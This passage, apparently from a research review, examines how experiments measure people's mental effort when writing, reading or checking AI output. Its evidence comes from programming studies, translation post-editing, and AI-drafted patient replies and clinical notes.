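White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, used the test with 20 students who read computer code with and without AI. They chose a vibration because a light could have interfered with reading, and attached the button to the thumb of the student's non-dominant hand. Typing could still delay a press simply because the hand was busy. The students typed only when they had AI, so including those periods would have inflated the apparent effect of AI by about a fifth. The researchers sensibly removed them, so their figures leave out any effort that went into typing the prompts.

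Response times also exclude the signals a person misses. If the analyst is too absorbed to notice a signal, her average leaves out one of her most demanding moments. Researchers therefore also count misses, but people sitting at a desk miss so few signals that the count may reveal little.

The test can't show whether extra load comes from useful thinking or wasted effort. The analyst may respond slowly because she is working out that the column includes businesses, or because the draft is badly laid out and she keeps losing her place. White and colleagues acknowledge that higher load can reflect engagement that helps people remember what they read. The Purdue dissertation proposed separate variables for "effective" and "ineffective" workload, but its experiments did not fully validate how these variables depend on the task and the person.

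Measuring how quickly someone responds to signals also can't show whether their work is safe. ISO gives the example of a driver who looks away from the road for several seconds to watch a pedestrian, which takes little thought but greatly increases the risk of a crash. Similarly, an analyst can respond quickly to every signal and still miss a wrong figure in what she is reading.

### Bodily signals

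Mental effort also has physical effects, which sensors can record without the person doing anything extra. But many other things cause the same effects.

Pupils widen slightly when people concentrate, for example when they hold more digits in memory, and a camera can track the change from moment to moment. But light affects pupil size much more. If an analyst switches from a bright document to a dark spreadsheet, her pupils will widen whether or not the spreadsheet is difficult. Strong emotion also widens them.

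Heart-rate variability is how much the time between heartbeats varies. A common measure is the standard deviation of those intervals, which tends to fall under mental load. It also changes with breathing, posture, movement and stress, and wrist sensors easily lose the pulse when the wearer moves. In the SAP study, only 263 of 382 tasks had usable pulse data.

Skin conductance is how easily electricity passes through the skin, and it rises with sweat. Sensors measure both its general level and brief jumps, which reflect arousal of any kind. Reading a difficult table could cause a jump, but so could an angry email from a client, and a warm office can raise the level all afternoon.

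Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As people hold more in mind, slow "theta" waves over the front of the head tend to get stronger, while "alpha" waves towards the back get weaker. Electrical signals from blinks and jaw movements can mask both kinds of wave, and drowsiness also changes them. White and colleagues add that the equipment is expensive and hard to calibrate, which makes it impractical in an ordinary office.

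Physical signals such as pulse and skin conductance can distinguish easy tasks from hard ones in laboratories, but they have done less well in real workplaces. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues had 21 professional developers wear wristbands over four days and rate the load of each task they did. The type of task, its length and whether the developer used AI together explained 32% of the variation in the ratings. Adding the pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature data explained only about two percentage points more. Only one of eleven individual measures, the variation in skin temperature during a task, improved the predictions after correction for multiple tests.

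The wristbands may still have measured mental effort, because the study was too small to rule out weak effects and judged the signals by how well they matched people's ratings, which are also imperfect. But an employer who wants to find out which reviews are exhausting would learn more by asking what people were working on than by buying wristbands.

### Pauses and eye movements

Researchers also infer mental effort from how a person behaves during the task. Software can log keystrokes, edits, scrolling and which files the person opens, and an eye tracker can record fixations, the brief moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Researchers use these records to calculate how often and how long the person paused, how long each fixation lasted, and how often the eyes returned to an earlier passage. Longer pauses and more rereading often mean that the text was difficult.

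These measures are very useful for studying review because they show where the effort went. A single rating covers the whole hour, while an eye tracker might show that the analyst spent eleven minutes on the main table and four seconds on the heat pump paragraph. If the log shows that she never opened the spreadsheet, she can't have checked the 52,000 against it.

Where a reviewer looks and how long she pauses don't reliably show what she is thinking about. She may look straight at a column heading without taking in that the column covers businesses. During a three-minute pause, she could be comparing two explanations for a rise in sales or reading a text message. ISO makes a related distinction in its work on driving. It uses glance measurements mainly to assess how much a device occupies the driver's eyes, and it standardized the detection-response task because it had no method specifically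 for cognitive load.

### Why ratings and performance disagree

People usually rate a task as harder when they do it badly. When ratings and performance don't match in this way, psychologists call it a dissociation. *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload* (Wickens and Yeh, 1988) explains dissociations with the theory that people have several separate mental resources, such as one for spatial information and another for words. Performance depends on how much of these resources a person uses, how efficiently they use them, and whether two tasks compete for the same one. Ratings depend more on the total amount used and on the demands on working memory.

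Yeh and Wickens had tested an earlier version of the theory in three experiments, described in *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance* (1984). People used a joystick to control a moving cursor, searched their memory for items they had just learned, or did both at once.

As the theory predicted, motivating people with an unpleasant tone after large errors made them control the cursor better but report a higher workload. Similarly, an analyst who knows that a client will examine every figure may catch more errors and find the review more tiring. Her higher workload rating would then be a sign that she was doing the job properly. Conversely, Yeh and Wickens cite a 1978 study by Tulga in which overloaded people lowered their standards, performed worse and felt less loaded. A reviewer who has given up on checking the sources might likewise report a low workload.

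Compared with one hard task, two easy tasks done at once also felt harder than people's performance suggested. This pattern appeared in 26 of 30 statistical comparisons. Yeh and Wickens attribute it to the effort of coordinating the tasks, which occupies working memory even when performance on neither task suffers much. In another condition, people performed much better when they could see a symbol that predicted where the cursor was going. Their workload ratings did not reflect the full benefit, apparently because they now had two things to watch. An AI draft shown beside its sources might similarly help the analyst produce a better report while giving her more to keep track of.

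Competition between tasks affected performance more than it affected ratings. Controlling a cursor is a spatial task, and people did worse when they combined it with a spatial memory task than with a verbal one, but their ratings differed less. The evidence for this was weaker, with 15 of 36 comparisons significant. Yeh and Wickens also expected ratings to reflect the load of perceiving and thinking more than the load of responding, but only 2 of 12 comparisons supported this, and 5 went significantly the other way.

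According to a theory by Ericsson and Simon, people can describe only what passes through working memory, so they don't notice the effort of automatic processes. Once a task exceeds the capacity of working memory, their ratings of mental effort also become less accurate. Ratings may therefore be least informative during the hardest parts of a review.

White and colleagues connect this research with their own finding that AI assistance slowed the students' responses to the vibration without a detectable change in their NASA-TLX ratings. They conclude that the students did not notice the extra effort. The older theory doesn't quite predict that, because it implies that managing a second task should raise people's ratings. Alternatively, the students may have felt some extra strain, but there were too few questionnaires to detect it. The analysis used 8,048 response times but only about 120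 questionnaires, one for each student and task, and the students filled them in after a quiz as well as the reading.

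## Experiments on AI tools, time and effort

In the experiment by White and colleagues, students responded more slowly to a vibration when they read code with a chatbot, which suggests that AI made the reading more demanding. In other experiments, people who used AI reported less effort than people who worked alone. Both findings can be right, because AI can do some of a person's work and also give them more to check.

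### Reading code with a chatbot

Each of the 20 students in the vibration experiment read six Java programs, two of about 30 lines, two of about 45 and two of about 70. For one program of each length, they could consult Google's chatbot Gemini on a second screen. They could ask it anything, or paste in the whole program and ask for an explanation. Then they lost access to the chatbot and answered four multiple-choice questions about the code, which they could still see.

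Students responded to the vibration 11.2% more slowly in the tasks with AI. They were 12.7% slower while reading and 6.9% slower during the quiz. They also missed about 7% of the vibrations with AI, compared with 3% without it. The slowdown appeared at all three program lengths and was not detectably smaller for students who knew Java better.

White and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the extra work of using a chatbot. A student still has to understand the program, but also has to decide what to ask, read the reply and judge whether it is correct. Several students said they checked the chatbot's explanation against their own reading, especially when the code was complicated.

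Nobody was using AI during the quiz, so the slower responses there need another explanation. White and colleagues suggest that the chatbot had kept students from working through the code themselves, so they understood it less well and had to work harder to answer. Roughly a quarter of the students let the chatbot's explanations replace reading the code, including one who "almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code". But the students may also have been more tired because the reading had been more demanding, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

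The extra load brought no visible improvement in comprehension. The average quiz score was 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. But students got every question right in about half of the quizzes, which left little room for AI to help. A harder quiz might have shown a benefit or a loss.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about reviewing AI output. The researchers wrote the programs themselves, avoiding unfamiliar constructions, and didn't ask the students to find faults or decide whether to accept the code. The students had to check the chatbot's explanation instead. They were like an analyst who has to read a colleague's report and gets an AI summary with it. The summary gives her more to read, whereas an AI draft would save her from writing one herself.

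The students also couldn't finish early. The button to continue appeared only after two and a half to three and a half minutes, depending on the length of the program, and the page moved on by itself after four to six minutes. Even a student who understood the code within a minute, thanks to the chatbot, had to wait. The experiment therefore measured how intense the reading was but could not show whether AI reduced accumulated effort. If a chatbot made reading 10% more intense but 20% shorter, accumulated effort would fall by 12% (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88).

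Inexperience and the setup may also have added to the load. Half of the students said they never or rarely used AI tools of this kind, and the chatbot was in a separate browser window, whereas many professionals have one built into their programming software.

### Whether the extra effort went unnoticed

The students did not rate the tasks with AI as significantly easier, despite the paper's title, *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*. The difference between their NASA-TLX scores with and without AI had a p-value of 0.18, which means that if AI made no difference to the ratings, a gap at least this large would appear in about 18% of such experiments. A separate question about task difficulty gave a similar result.

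That isn't evidence that the tasks felt equally hard. The researchers roughly calculated that an experiment with 20 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.66 standard deviations between two conditions. That is a fairly large effect, and the experiment could easily miss a smaller one. To show that the ratings were practically equal, the researchers would have had to decide in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then show that their data ruled out anything larger.

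Another problem is that the students filled in the questionnaire after the quiz. In both conditions, they responded to the vibration more slowly during the quiz than while reading, so the quiz was probably more demanding. They took the quiz without AI, and the gap between the conditions was about half as large then as during reading. If the students were mostly thinking of the quiz when they rated the task, their ratings are a poor measure of how reading with the chatbot felt.

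This experiment is weak evidence that people underestimate the mental load of working with AI, though the idea is still plausible. The older research on dissociation gives reasons to expect ratings and performance to diverge, and a fluent explanation may make a task feel easier than it is. A better test would include many more people and collect their ratings right after the reading, before the quiz.

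### Harder tasks attract AI

In a four-day study by Brandebusemeyer and colleagues, 21 developers at SAP reported a higher load when they used AI. Tasks done with AI scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for type of work, task length and differences between developers.

The type of work explained more of the variation than AI did. Development tasks, such as coding, debugging and code review, scored 1.4 points higher than miscellaneous activities, such as administration and breaks. Longer tasks also scored higher, by about 0.4 points for each extra hour. Data from the developers' wristbands added little to these findings.

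The developers chose when to use AI, so the one-point gap doesn't show that AI raised the load. If a developer fixes a routine fault by hand and takes a baffling one to a chatbot, the developer will give the task with AI a higher load rating even if the chatbot made it easier. Adjusting for the type of work doesn't solve this, since both tasks count as development.

Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, looked at the same group's development tasks separately. The developers used AI for 55% of those tasks and for only about 8% of their other work. Among development tasks, load averaged 4.72 with AI and 4.14 without, a gap of 0.58 points. The remaining gap could still come from the choice of tasks, because some programming tasks are much harder than others. The researchers had also encouraged everyone to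 use AI for at least an hour a day, so the developers may have used it for tasks where they normally wouldn't.

The same people also took part in sessions where the researchers set the tasks, and the result was the opposite. They wrote, debugged, tested and documented code, summarized text and brainstormed, with or without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Developers who used only Copilot's in-code suggestions, or only its chat window, finished faster and reported a lower workload than those who worked without Copilot. Developers who used both during one task had neither advantage.

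Copilot's apparent benefit is also uncertain. The developers chose which features to use, so using both may have been a sign that a task was going badly. Every task without Copilot was done on the first day, so practice may have helped the Copilot group, although the researchers found no significant difference between the days. Still, the same developers reported less load with AI on tasks that someone else had chosen, but more on tasks they had chosen to use it for.

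A similar reversal appears in much larger samples. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people small tasks such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. In one study, they randomly assigned 1,001 people to work alone or with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In another, 498 people did tasks from the same set and chose each time whether to use GPT-4o. Everyone rated their effort on a seven-point scale.

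| Who decided whether to use AI | Average effort alone | Average effort with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers, at random | 2.36 | 1.74 |
| The participant, for each task | 1.99 | 2.11 |

When participants could choose, the average for working alone was lower and the average for working with AI was higher. This is consistent with people doing the tasks they found easy and giving the rest to the chatbot. They used AI for 57% of the harder tasks and 38% of the easier ones. In a third study, with 592 people, those who chose to use AI also reported slightly more effort than those who didn't, and took seven seconds longer.

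This comparison makes people's choice of which tasks to use AI for a serious alternative explanation for the ratings at SAP. It doesn't prove that explanation, because the two rows come from separate groups of people and the gap under free choice is only 0.12 points. Random assignment gives better evidence of how AI affects effort, because people can't save AI for the tasks they dread.

AI did not necessarily make the SAP developers' work easier. Their tasks lasted about 50 minutes on average, and they had to fit what the AI wrote into a large body of existing code. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues cite a longer survey by Vella and Blincoe, in which developers said they spent less time writing code but more effort directing, reviewing and correcting AI output. The SAP developers may have both picked harder tasks for AI and found its output demanding to check.

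### Why a general opinion can differ from task ratings

Before the study, the SAP developers rated how much they agreed that AI reduces their mental effort. They averaged 3.59 on a scale from 1 to 5, closer to agreement than to neutrality. This seems inconsistent with the higher load they later reported for tasks with AI.

But the general statement compares a task done with AI to the same task done without it, while the task ratings compare it to whatever else the developer did that week. A developer might rate a difficult fault at 5 with AI's help, when it would have been a 6 without, and rate a routine fix by hand at 3. AI saved her a point of effort on the fault, yet it scores two points higher than the routine fix she did without AI.

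General opinions also depend on memory, and Brandebusemeyer and colleagues point out that recent or striking experiences can dominate them. A developer may remember the afternoon when AI wrote a hundred tedious tests for her and forget the hours she spent checking ordinary suggestions.

People may also overestimate how much effort AI saves. In the random-assignment study in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, a separate group of 600 people predicted how much effort the tasks would take. They expected AI to lower effort by 0.90 points, but it lowered it by 0.62. They accurately predicted the effort of working with AI but overestimated how hard the tasks would be without it. A developer who now rarely writes tests by hand might likewise overestimate how hard it is to write them.

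Both answers in the SAP results were reports of how the work felt, one in general and one task by task, so the results don't show a gap between felt and measured effort.

### When AI does the work

Random assignment also gives the clearest evidence that AI can reduce effort without saving time. In Yu and colleagues' preregistered study of 1,237 people, 401 predicted how long tasks would take and 836 did them. Effort fell by 0.61 points with AI, while completion times stayed about the same overall.

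AI made the harder tasks 26 seconds faster but didn't change the time spent on the easier ones, a difference that doesn't show up in the averages. Only three of the 24 tasks were significantly faster with AI, including summarizing a long article and editing a long text, but 15 took significantly less effort. For a task such as naming an Olympic medalist, typing a question can take as long as thinking of the answer, even though it feels like less work.

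Every task took less than five minutes, and most left little to review. One exception was a logic problem that asked people to build an argument with the same form as an example about rain, sun and rainbows. People took about 111 seconds longer on it with AI than without, because GPT-4o tended to give long replies full of logical notation. One participant told the model that its answer was "getting a bit abstruse". People spent nearly two minutes longer reading and dealing with the reply than writing their prompts.

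That was one problem out of 24, so it can't show how often AI makes work slower. But it shows that when people find an answer harder to understand than the question, the extra reading can take more time than the help saves.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) used longer tasks, giving computer science students 30 minutes to solve three programming problems of increasing difficulty. Some could use ChatGPT with GPT-4.5, and others could use Google with its AI features turned off. The researchers analysed the results of 55 students.

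Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the problems and took an average of 16.4 minutes, while students without it scored 69% and took 24.1 minutes. On a scale from 1 to 9, both groups rated their effort on the first problem at about 2.9. By the third problem, effort ratings had risen less with ChatGPT, to about 4.0, than without it, to about 5.2. Both groups noticed that the problems were getting harder, and their difficulty ratings did not diverge significantly.

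Here AI reduced both the intensity of the effort and the time it lasted. Multiplying each problem's average rating by its average time gives a rough total of 60 with ChatGPT and 117 without it. As with the analyst's hours, the rating scale is too crude for the exact ratio to mean much, but total effort clearly fell.

The students with ChatGPT remembered less of what they had handed in. On a test straight afterwards, they scored 41%, compared with 53% for the other group. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%, so the groups forgot at about the same rate and the difference must have arisen during the session. Immediately after the session, 48% of the ChatGPT group accurately recalled a line of their own submitted code, compared with 85% of the others.

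They may have remembered less because they thought less about the code, or just because they spent less time with it. The researchers could not separate these explanations. Remembering less may not matter to someone who only needs working code, but it would matter to an analyst who signs a report and has to answer a client's questions about it two days later.

Bergh and colleagues also measured the students' pupils and heart rates, but found no significant difference between the groups in how these changed. The heart data were usable for only about a third of the task periods, so this result is inconclusive.

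Another experiment did find physical signs of lower engagement. For *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), Burelli, Calefato and colleagues recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 60 students in Italy and Denmark while they wrote two programs, one with ChatGPT and one without. The instructions were mostly diagrams, which made it harder to paste the whole task into the chatbot.

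During the first program, students with AI had a lower ratio of theta to alpha brain waves than students without it, which usually indicates a lower mental load. During the second, students with AI blinked more often, which can mean that people are concentrating less on their reading. Neither difference is strong evidence alone, because each appeared in only one of the two programs and each comparison was between different people. Skin conductance and heart-rate variability did not clearly differ between work with AI and work without it.

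### What AI replaced, and what people checked

Students in White and colleagues' experiment had to read a program whether or not they used AI. A chatbot could help them understand the program, but it also gave them more text to read. In the programming experiments, AI could write the code, which was most of the job. These two uses of AI probably affect effort differently.

When the analyst reviews an AI draft of her market report, she no longer has to write it, but she has to understand twenty pages she didn't write. Her situation is probably closer to the experiments with small tasks and student programs in the work she saves, and to the code-reading experiment in the work that remains. None of these experiments shows how the two add up for a long report.

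The instruments also measure effort over different periods. Slower responses to a vibration show that reading was more intense at that moment, while a rating given after a task covers the whole task, including the parts AI removed. A student could therefore concentrate harder than usual while reading code from ChatGPT and still report less effort overall, because the tool had saved her twenty minutes of writing.

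How much people check may matter even more. In Bergh and colleagues' experiment, 15 of the 29 students with ChatGPT pasted in the instructions or starting code and accepted the solution. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and colleagues did not plan to compare these groups, so the average effort rating covers two quite different kinds of work.

The students seem to have lost few marks by accepting the solutions, since ChatGPT could solve introductory problems when it had the full instructions. If it had been wrong more often, students who accepted its answers would have reported the same low effort and handed in worse programs. A low effort rating from this experiment doesn't show that the code was easy to review, because many students barely reviewed it.

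In an experiment by Tang et al. (2024), programmers checked and repaired AI-written code while the researchers tracked their eye movements and collected NASA-TLX workload ratings. According to Burelli and colleagues, those who knew that AI had written the code performed better but had a higher workload. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues report that this knowledge led people to put more effort into inspecting the code and looking for errors. The higher workload seems to have come from reviewing the code better.

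### Comparing AI-written and human-written code

None of the experiments above both had professionals review AI-written work at their own pace and measured their mental load with more than a questionnaire. The SAP field study comes closest. The researchers collected bodily signals as well as ratings from professional developers working at their own pace. But for each task, the developers recorded only whether they had used AI and whether it had helped, not how much of its output they had checked. A task could count as "with AI" whether a developer spent an hour tracing faults in generated code or asked a chatbot one question and did the rest by hand.

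The work has also changed since these experiments. The SAP developers took part in the second quarter of 2025, and most of the experiments with chatbots used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.5. Agents can now return the equivalent of a day's programming at once. A better model may make fewer mistakes per page but give the reviewer far more pages, so the results for short programs and thank-you notes are a weak guide to how much mental effort it takes to review an agent's work.

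The experiments also don't show whether AI-written code is harder to review than human-written code. Tang et al. tested whether knowing where code came from changes how people check it, which is a different question. One developer in the SAP study complained about "verbose code that is hard to review", but people also write verbose code.

To answer the question, researchers would need pairs of programs that do the same job, one written by AI and one by a person, with a similar number of known faults. Using only programs of equal length would remove one way in which AI output may be harder to review. If lengths varied, researchers would have to report both total effort and effort per line. They would also have to hide who wrote each program. Otherwise, if reviewers worked harder on the AI-written code, nobody could tell whether it was harder to review or the reviewers trusted it less.

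## Evidence from translation and medical documentation

Translators have been correcting machine drafts for more than two decades, and physicians have recently started correcting AI-written notes and messages. Studies in both professions have compared this work with writing from scratch, and some measured mental effort as well as time.

### One missing word

Translators call correcting a machine translation "post-editing". In a 2001 book, Hans Krings divided the effort it takes into three kinds. Temporal effort is the time the job takes. Technical effort is the physical work of changing the text, which researchers count in keystrokes or edits. Cognitive effort is the mental effort of working out what needs changing.

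A machine-translated sentence can take very little typing to correct but a lot of thought. Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating post-editing effort*, give the example of a translation that reads "Do buy this product, it's their craziest invention!" when the original advised against buying it. A translator can fix the sentence by typing "not", an edit that Scarton and colleagues reasonably call simple. But first she has to read the original, keep its meaning in mind and notice that the fluent translation means the opposite. The mistake is very hard to spot for anyone who reads only the translation.

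The other example, "Six-hours battery, 30 minutes to full charge last", needs at least five edits, but readers can easily see that the wording is wrong and guess what it should be.

Researchers often measure technical effort with the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER):

HTER = number of edits ÷ number of words in the corrected version

Adding "not" is one edit in a nine-word sentence, so the HTER is 0.11. If the translator misses the mistake, the HTER is zero, the same as for a perfect translation.

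The edit rate also depends on who does the editing. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators made about 8 edits per hundred words of specialized text, while experts in language technology made over ten more. The researchers suggest that the translators were following established guidelines for post-editing. The experts' higher edit rate doesn't necessarily mean they put in proportionally more mental effort.

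### Fewer pauses in Hindi

The best evidence here against a large hidden effort is in *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma, 2021). Ten professionals translated 200 sentences from English news articles, half from scratch and half by correcting a machine translation. The results exclude one translator, who had accepted 68% of the machine's sentences unchanged. The other nine translated 359 words an hour from scratch and 979 when correcting. Correcting took 63% less time and 59% fewer keystrokes.

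They also paused much less, with pauses of more than a second falling from 31 per sentence to 12. The first pause, before the translator did anything, rose from 35.0 to 36.7 seconds, as might be expected with two sentences to read instead of one. Later pauses rose from 6.8 to 7.7 seconds on average. Neither increase was statistically significant, and total pause time was still much lower because there were so many fewer pauses.

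The pause count exaggerates the benefit, though. A pause in this study was a gap between keystrokes, so people who typed less had fewer chances to pause. Keystrokes fell by 59% and pauses by 63%, so the translators paused about as often per keystroke as before. Much of the drop in pauses may come from less typing. If a translator accepts a sentence unchanged, the log contains almost no pauses, whether she compared every word with the source or only glanced at the sentence.

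The translators who left the most machine-translated sentences unchanged gained the most speed. Five left at least 16% unchanged, and each worked at least 169% faster. The four who left 3% or fewer unchanged sped up by at most 105%, and one of them slowed down slightly. Five evaluators compared 47 pairs of translations and found no clear difference in quality, but a sample that small could easily miss a rare sentence whose meaning was reversed.

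An older study gives some support to the idea that post-editing is more intense. Ahsan and colleagues report that Plitt and Masselot found in 2010 that post-editing cut the time needed to translate from English into four European languages by 43%. Typing time fell by 70%, but pause time fell by only 31%. If typing and pausing made up all of the translators' time, pauses grew from about 69% of it to about 84%. Translators therefore spent a larger share of each hour on something other than typing, probably reading and deciding, although their total pause time still fell. Translation systems were much worse in 2010 than they are today, so these percentages should not be taken as current.

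People's impressions of their speed don't always match the measured times either. In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) had 18 professionals translate English texts into six languages. When they post-edited Google Translate output, the median gain in speed ranged from 32% for Vietnamese to 119% for Dutch. All 18 worked faster when post-editing, but four thought it was slower. The researchers suggest that a few especially bad machine translations shaped these opinions.

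### Newer tools for editors and translators

In *Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues, 2025), eight professional editors corrected English sentences, either in their original form or after a grammar tool had made a first attempt. The originals took 31.2 seconds each. The tools' versions took about 27, even though the editors had to read the original sentence alongside the corrected one.

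Rewriting took the most time, but deciding whether a sentence needed correcting also made a substantial difference. An edit count misses that decision when the sentence is left unchanged. Vadehra and colleagues did not measure mental effort, which they leave to future work, although their title suggests that time stands in for it. The tools they studied date from 2019 and 2020, so current ones might save more time.

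Some newer tools are designed to make checking easier. *TranslationCorrect* (2025) highlights probable errors before a person starts checking. People who used it rated their workload lower on the NASA-TLX than people who marked errors in an Excel spreadsheet. A spreadsheet is a weak baseline, and some of the benefit probably came from the better interface. *QE4PE* (2025), which tested similar highlights with professional translators, found that the translators' perceptions did not match the measured improvements in quality. It concludes that new tools should reduce the mental burden of post-editing as well as the time it takes.

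*CHORUS* (2026), a system for professional translators, uses all three of Krings's kinds of effort to decide which edits to learn from. It measures technical effort by counting keystrokes, but its measure of cognitive effort relies partly on ChatGPT's estimate of how stressed the translator is. That estimate may be good enough for personalizing a tool, but it is much weaker evidence of how hard someone was thinking than a response test or even a direct question.

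These studies offer a few signs that post-editing takes more intense mental effort than translating, mainly longer pauses and a larger share of time without typing, but none clearly shows that it takes more mental effort in total.

### AI replies to patients

Physicians answer many written messages from patients, and some hospitals now give them an AI draft of each reply. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-week study in which 162 clinicians at Stanford could start each reply from a draft by OpenAI's GPT-4 or from a blank page.

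The drafts saved no measurable time. Replying took an average of 260 seconds before the trial and 268 during it, and the change was not significant. But among the 73 clinicians who answered surveys both before and after, task load on a version of the NASA-TLX fell from 61.3 to 47.3 out of 100. Work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less mentally taxing than writing even when it takes just as long. One clinician said the drafts helped turn medical knowledge into language for patients, work they "hadn't ever realized" they were doing. Another found the draft to be extra work because they had to check whether it was appropriate before dealing with the patient's request.

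A 14-point drop is surprisingly large, however, because the clinicians used an average of only 8.6 drafts each in five weeks. They chose the draft for about 20% of the replies where one was available. Reading a draft and then ignoring it may have helped a little, and survey respondents may have used more drafts than the rest, but nine drafts still seem too few to explain such a large change. The study had no control group, and Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's novelty, or the clinicians' awareness of being studied, may have improved the ratings.

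Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) compared time more reliably in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*. They randomly assigned 52 physicians to get AI drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who had no drafts. With drafts, reading took 21.8% longer, the time spent replying did not significantly change, and replies were 17.9% longer. The extra reading took a typical physician only about five seconds per message. The study did not measure workload, so it can't confirm the Stanford result.

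One of its examples shows what the physicians had to do in those seconds. A patient wrote about a sore knee that had improved and an elbow that still hurt. The AI draft suggested considering an X-ray or physical therapy for the elbow. The physician thought an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury, so asked the patient to come in for an examination first, and kept only the draft's opening sentence about the knee. The draft supplied a friendly tone, but the physician still had to make the medical decision and reject one the AI had already made.

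*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* also found that time shifted from writing to reading, in a hospital outside the English-speaking world. Clinicians there used the draft for 58% of messages. Those who kept more than a tenth of a draft wrote their replies faster, but they spent longer reading beforehand, which cancelled the gain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found the same general pattern across several trials in working hospitals. Time savings were inconsistent and editing was almost universal, but many clinicians felt less burdened.

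### AI note-taking

An ambient AI scribe records a conversation between a physician and a patient and drafts the medical note, which the physician checks and corrects. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of working. These are the changes after two months, compared with the usual way of working. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

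| Scribe | Time spent on notes | Task load (0 to 400) | Work exhaustion (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAX Copilot | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) |
| Nabla | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

With DAX Copilot, time barely changed, but task load fell by the equivalent of 10 points out of 100. This result is stronger evidence than the Stanford study because it had a randomized control group. With Nabla, time fell, but the interval for the change in task load just includes zero.

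The intervals overlap so much that the two scribes could easily have the same effects, so the results don't show that one product saves effort and the other saves time. Physicians also knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their ratings, and the researchers say the workload and exhaustion results need confirmation in larger trials.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes another trial, which received no funding from the scribe's maker. Groups of clinicians started using the scribe at different times, so those still waiting served as a comparison. According to *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026), the trial followed 66 clinicians for 24 weeks, and a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points.

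Larger studies without random assignment suggest that scribes save a little time. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall.

Physicians may think AI scribes save them more time than they do. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, computer logs showed that physicians spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour less in a five-day week. Most of the physicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they cover different periods of the day and different groups of users. The physicians also reported that writing notes took less work, but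 their symptoms of burnout did not change significantly.

Other studies did find less burnout. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but the study had no control group. Burnout also depends on staffing, hours and many other things besides notes, so it is a poor measure of how hard it is to check a draft.

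Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of AI in health care and found that AI scribes generally lowered workload ratings. Effort ratings fell by 1.29 standard deviations in a pooled analysis of the two studies with suitable data. Documentation time fell by only 0.24 standard deviations, also based on two studies, with an interval that ran from a large decrease to a moderate increase. Most participants in the scribe studies had volunteered to try the tools early, which probably favours good results.

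None of the 21 studies used a validated measure of the burden of checking AI output, so the lower ratings don't show whether physicians found the notes easy to check or hardly checked them. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, which found lower NASA-TLX ratings in emergency departments, warns that some of the work may have moved from writing to looking for subtle errors and omissions. It recommends measuring writing, editing and vigilance separately. The notes in the Los Angeles trial did need checking, since physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies turned up "occasionally".

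### Which tasks get easier

Scribes may reduce effort without saving much time because they remove a task that physicians were doing alongside others. A physician who types during a conversation has to listen, think and write at once. Yeh and Wickens found in experiments that two tasks done together feel harder than performance alone would suggest. With a scribe, the physician can listen without typing, but the appointment still takes as long as the patient needs. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2% of the appointment in simulations, but the appointments did not become significantly shorter.

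The physician also heard the conversation, so she already knows roughly what the note should contain. A translator has the original sentence on the screen. Both can judge a draft without first rebuilding the reasoning behind it. The analyst with her market report has a harder job because she has to find the right spreadsheet and work out why the AI system chose that column. Results from scribes therefore probably make reviewing look easier than it would be for her.

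The clinicians in these studies could also ignore the AI's drafts and save the tool for cases where they expected it to help. The Stanford clinicians mostly wrote their own replies, and the Los Angeles physicians used their scribes in only about a third of visits. The studies therefore measured the effect of having access to a tool, which may be much more pleasant than having to review everything it produces.

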